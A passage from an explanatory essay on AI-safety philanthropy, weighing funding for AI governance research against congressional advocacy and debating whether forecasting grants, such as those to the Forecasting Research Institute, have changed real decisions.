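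The author based the estimate on job titles from LinkedIn and organisations' websites, and divided managers and support staff between the two groups. The estimate left out the author's own ten colleagues, who were likely to lose their jobs because most of the large funders had turned their group down. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. The estimate also left out 64 researchers at three British organisations, and adding only them to the original figures would raise the ratio to about 4.8. The author did not publish the list, so readers cannot check how each person was classified, but even a fair number of mistakes would not remove the imbalance.

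The argument depends on how many steps separate a piece of work from a change in AI companies' incentives.

| Steps away | Kind of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Governing | Passing a law that penalises reckless developers |
| 1 | Persuading the government | Giving a member of Congress questions for a hearing |
| 2 | Drafting | Writing the text of a bill |
| 3 | Commenting on policy | Arguing over how much computing power should trigger a rule |
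| 4 | Theorising | Listing the risks and benefits of open models |

Work lower in the table helps only if somebody does the work above it. A surveyor, for example, is very useful to a thousand builders but almost useless to a single builder, who will never build enough houses to need a perfect street plan. The author thought most AI governance research was at the bottom of the table, and that good proposals had sat in preprints for years because nobody had turned them into bills.

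Congress seemed to need much simpler material. In December 2024 the author met at least five congressional offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. In April 2025 the director of a district office asked for material explaining what a data centre is. Neither a journal article nor most LessWrong essays would have helped these offices.

If the author is right, funders freed researchers from having to publish in journals without bringing them much closer to officials. Much of the work was still academic in style but appeared on websites. The author blamed this partly on the funders' staff, where people with research backgrounds outnumbered those with advocacy backgrounds by about four to one, and partly on the lack of written criteria. The Center for AI Policy had never learned how many meetings with officials, edited bills or press mentions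 its donors expected for $2 million. An open-ended grant does not require a writer to address either decision-makers or journals.

The author had an obvious interest in more money for advocacy. The surveyor comparison also depends on people already knowing what to build. Advocates who persuade Congress to pass a bad law may make the next law harder to pass. The author replied that almost any policy would be better than none, a view that more research might support or undermine. Some researchers also brief officials. The author allowed for this by assuming that every researcher spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and was half as effective at it as a professional, which still left nearly three researchers for every advocate.

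### Does forecasting deserve the money?

A similar dispute about forecasting began in 2026. A former number one on the prediction site Manifold, who had also made money betting on real events, wrote *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. The author estimated that effective altruists had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting and could not point to a clearly better decision as a result. The author argued that hits-based giving may have justified the first grants, but that it also requires funders to stop when grants don't produce hits.

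By then Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, had already cut back. On 25 February it told applicants in its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer projects than planned. The fund granted $15.9 million in 2025, according to a commenter. It has been inactive since 30 March, though Coefficient Giving still makes important forecasting grants through its other funds.

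The critic mainly meant the kind of forecasting Philip Tetlock studied, in which many people estimate the probability of a precisely defined event. In the LessWrong comments on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, Eli Lifland partly agreed that this work has a poor record. He was more excited by scenarios such as AI 2027 and by Open Philanthropy's long reports, which he valued mainly for new ways of thinking about AI rather than for their numbers. The critic was also sceptical of AI 2027, and feared that its early dates would make people who warn about AI look like the boy who cried wolf.

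The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive replied in *Comment on Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop* that the institute had informed AI companies' policies on when more capable models need stronger safeguards, advised senior American national security officials and contributed to research at British and American agencies. Most of the details, they said, were confidential. They also admitted that the impact was far from what they had long hoped for, and that both experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI's progress.

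One example in the reply is easier to check because it appears in a public announcement. The institute's tournament on existential risks suggested that AI would soon master most existing benchmarks, which helped inspire Open Philanthropy's call for better ones. The announcement of that call cites the tournament. So the clearest public example of a decision-maker using the research is a philanthropic funder that had paid for the institute's work.

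The institute shares evidence of its other successes mainly with its funders. In a later comment, the chief executive explained that funders receive confidential case studies and judge their value. For the public, the institute has set targets for citations in prominent places, and its research already appears in the International AI Safety Report and major newspapers. These targets have the same weakness as the academic citation metrics that universities use, since a report can cite a forecast without anybody acting on it.

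The critic wanted a more demanding measure that multiplied the value of each changed decision by how much more likely the institute had made it. A forecast that raised the chance of a $100 million improvement by 5 percentage points would be worth $5 million. Both the value and the change in probability would be guesses, but funders who have seen the private evidence could publish their estimates.

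A company's use of research doesn't show that the research did good, either. One reader pointed out that superforecasters in the institute's tournament had put the chance of extinction from AI at about 1 per cent, which the reader thought absurdly low. Advice based on such figures might have made companies' safety policies worse. The chief executive replied that the work with companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists broadly agreed.

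### What officials do with a forecast

*Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers* is by a former senior adviser at the British Treasury who now runs the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting. It explains that senior officials and the minister's private office have to clear advice before it reaches a minister, and that they are likely to send back a bare probability as too technical. Some ministers the adviser worked with could not read a graph properly. Of the dozens of officials asked about the big forecasting reports, most laughed and said they had no time to read them. The British government and American intelligence had both closed their internal forecasting markets.

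The founder of two forecasting software companies reported much the same from 20 years of work with more than 150 companies, agencies and think tanks. The founder said clients cancelled because too few employees took part or because managers ignored the results, especially when acting on them would have meant admitting a mistake. None had ever cancelled because the forecasts were inaccurate. Both accounts come from people who sell help with using forecasts, so they have a reason to blame how forecasts are used, but they are also admitting that their own customers often didn't listen.

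There are some signs that forecasting is being used. A representative of the Swift Centre said in the debate that the centre was advising a British minister's team on a central piece of policy and had worked with leading AI companies. A grantmaker at Founders Pledge, which advises donors, had investigated a grant to start a forecasting practice at a security think tank. Nearly everyone interviewed thought the forecasts mattered less than the process of making them, which forces people to ask clear questions and reveals where they disagree. The former Treasury adviser agrees. If two people in a meeting give probabilities 40 percentage points apart, they discover a disagreement that words like "likely" would have hidden.

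Work of this kind happens in meetings and may produce no publication. It was also harder to fund. A few years ago, the adviser had interest from the Bank of England and from the team that trains Britain's 50,000 policy officials, but could not raise money for the workshops they wanted or for the six months it would take to get through government purchasing rules. A year later, the adviser joined the Swift Centre to work on a funded research project about why officials do not use forecasts.
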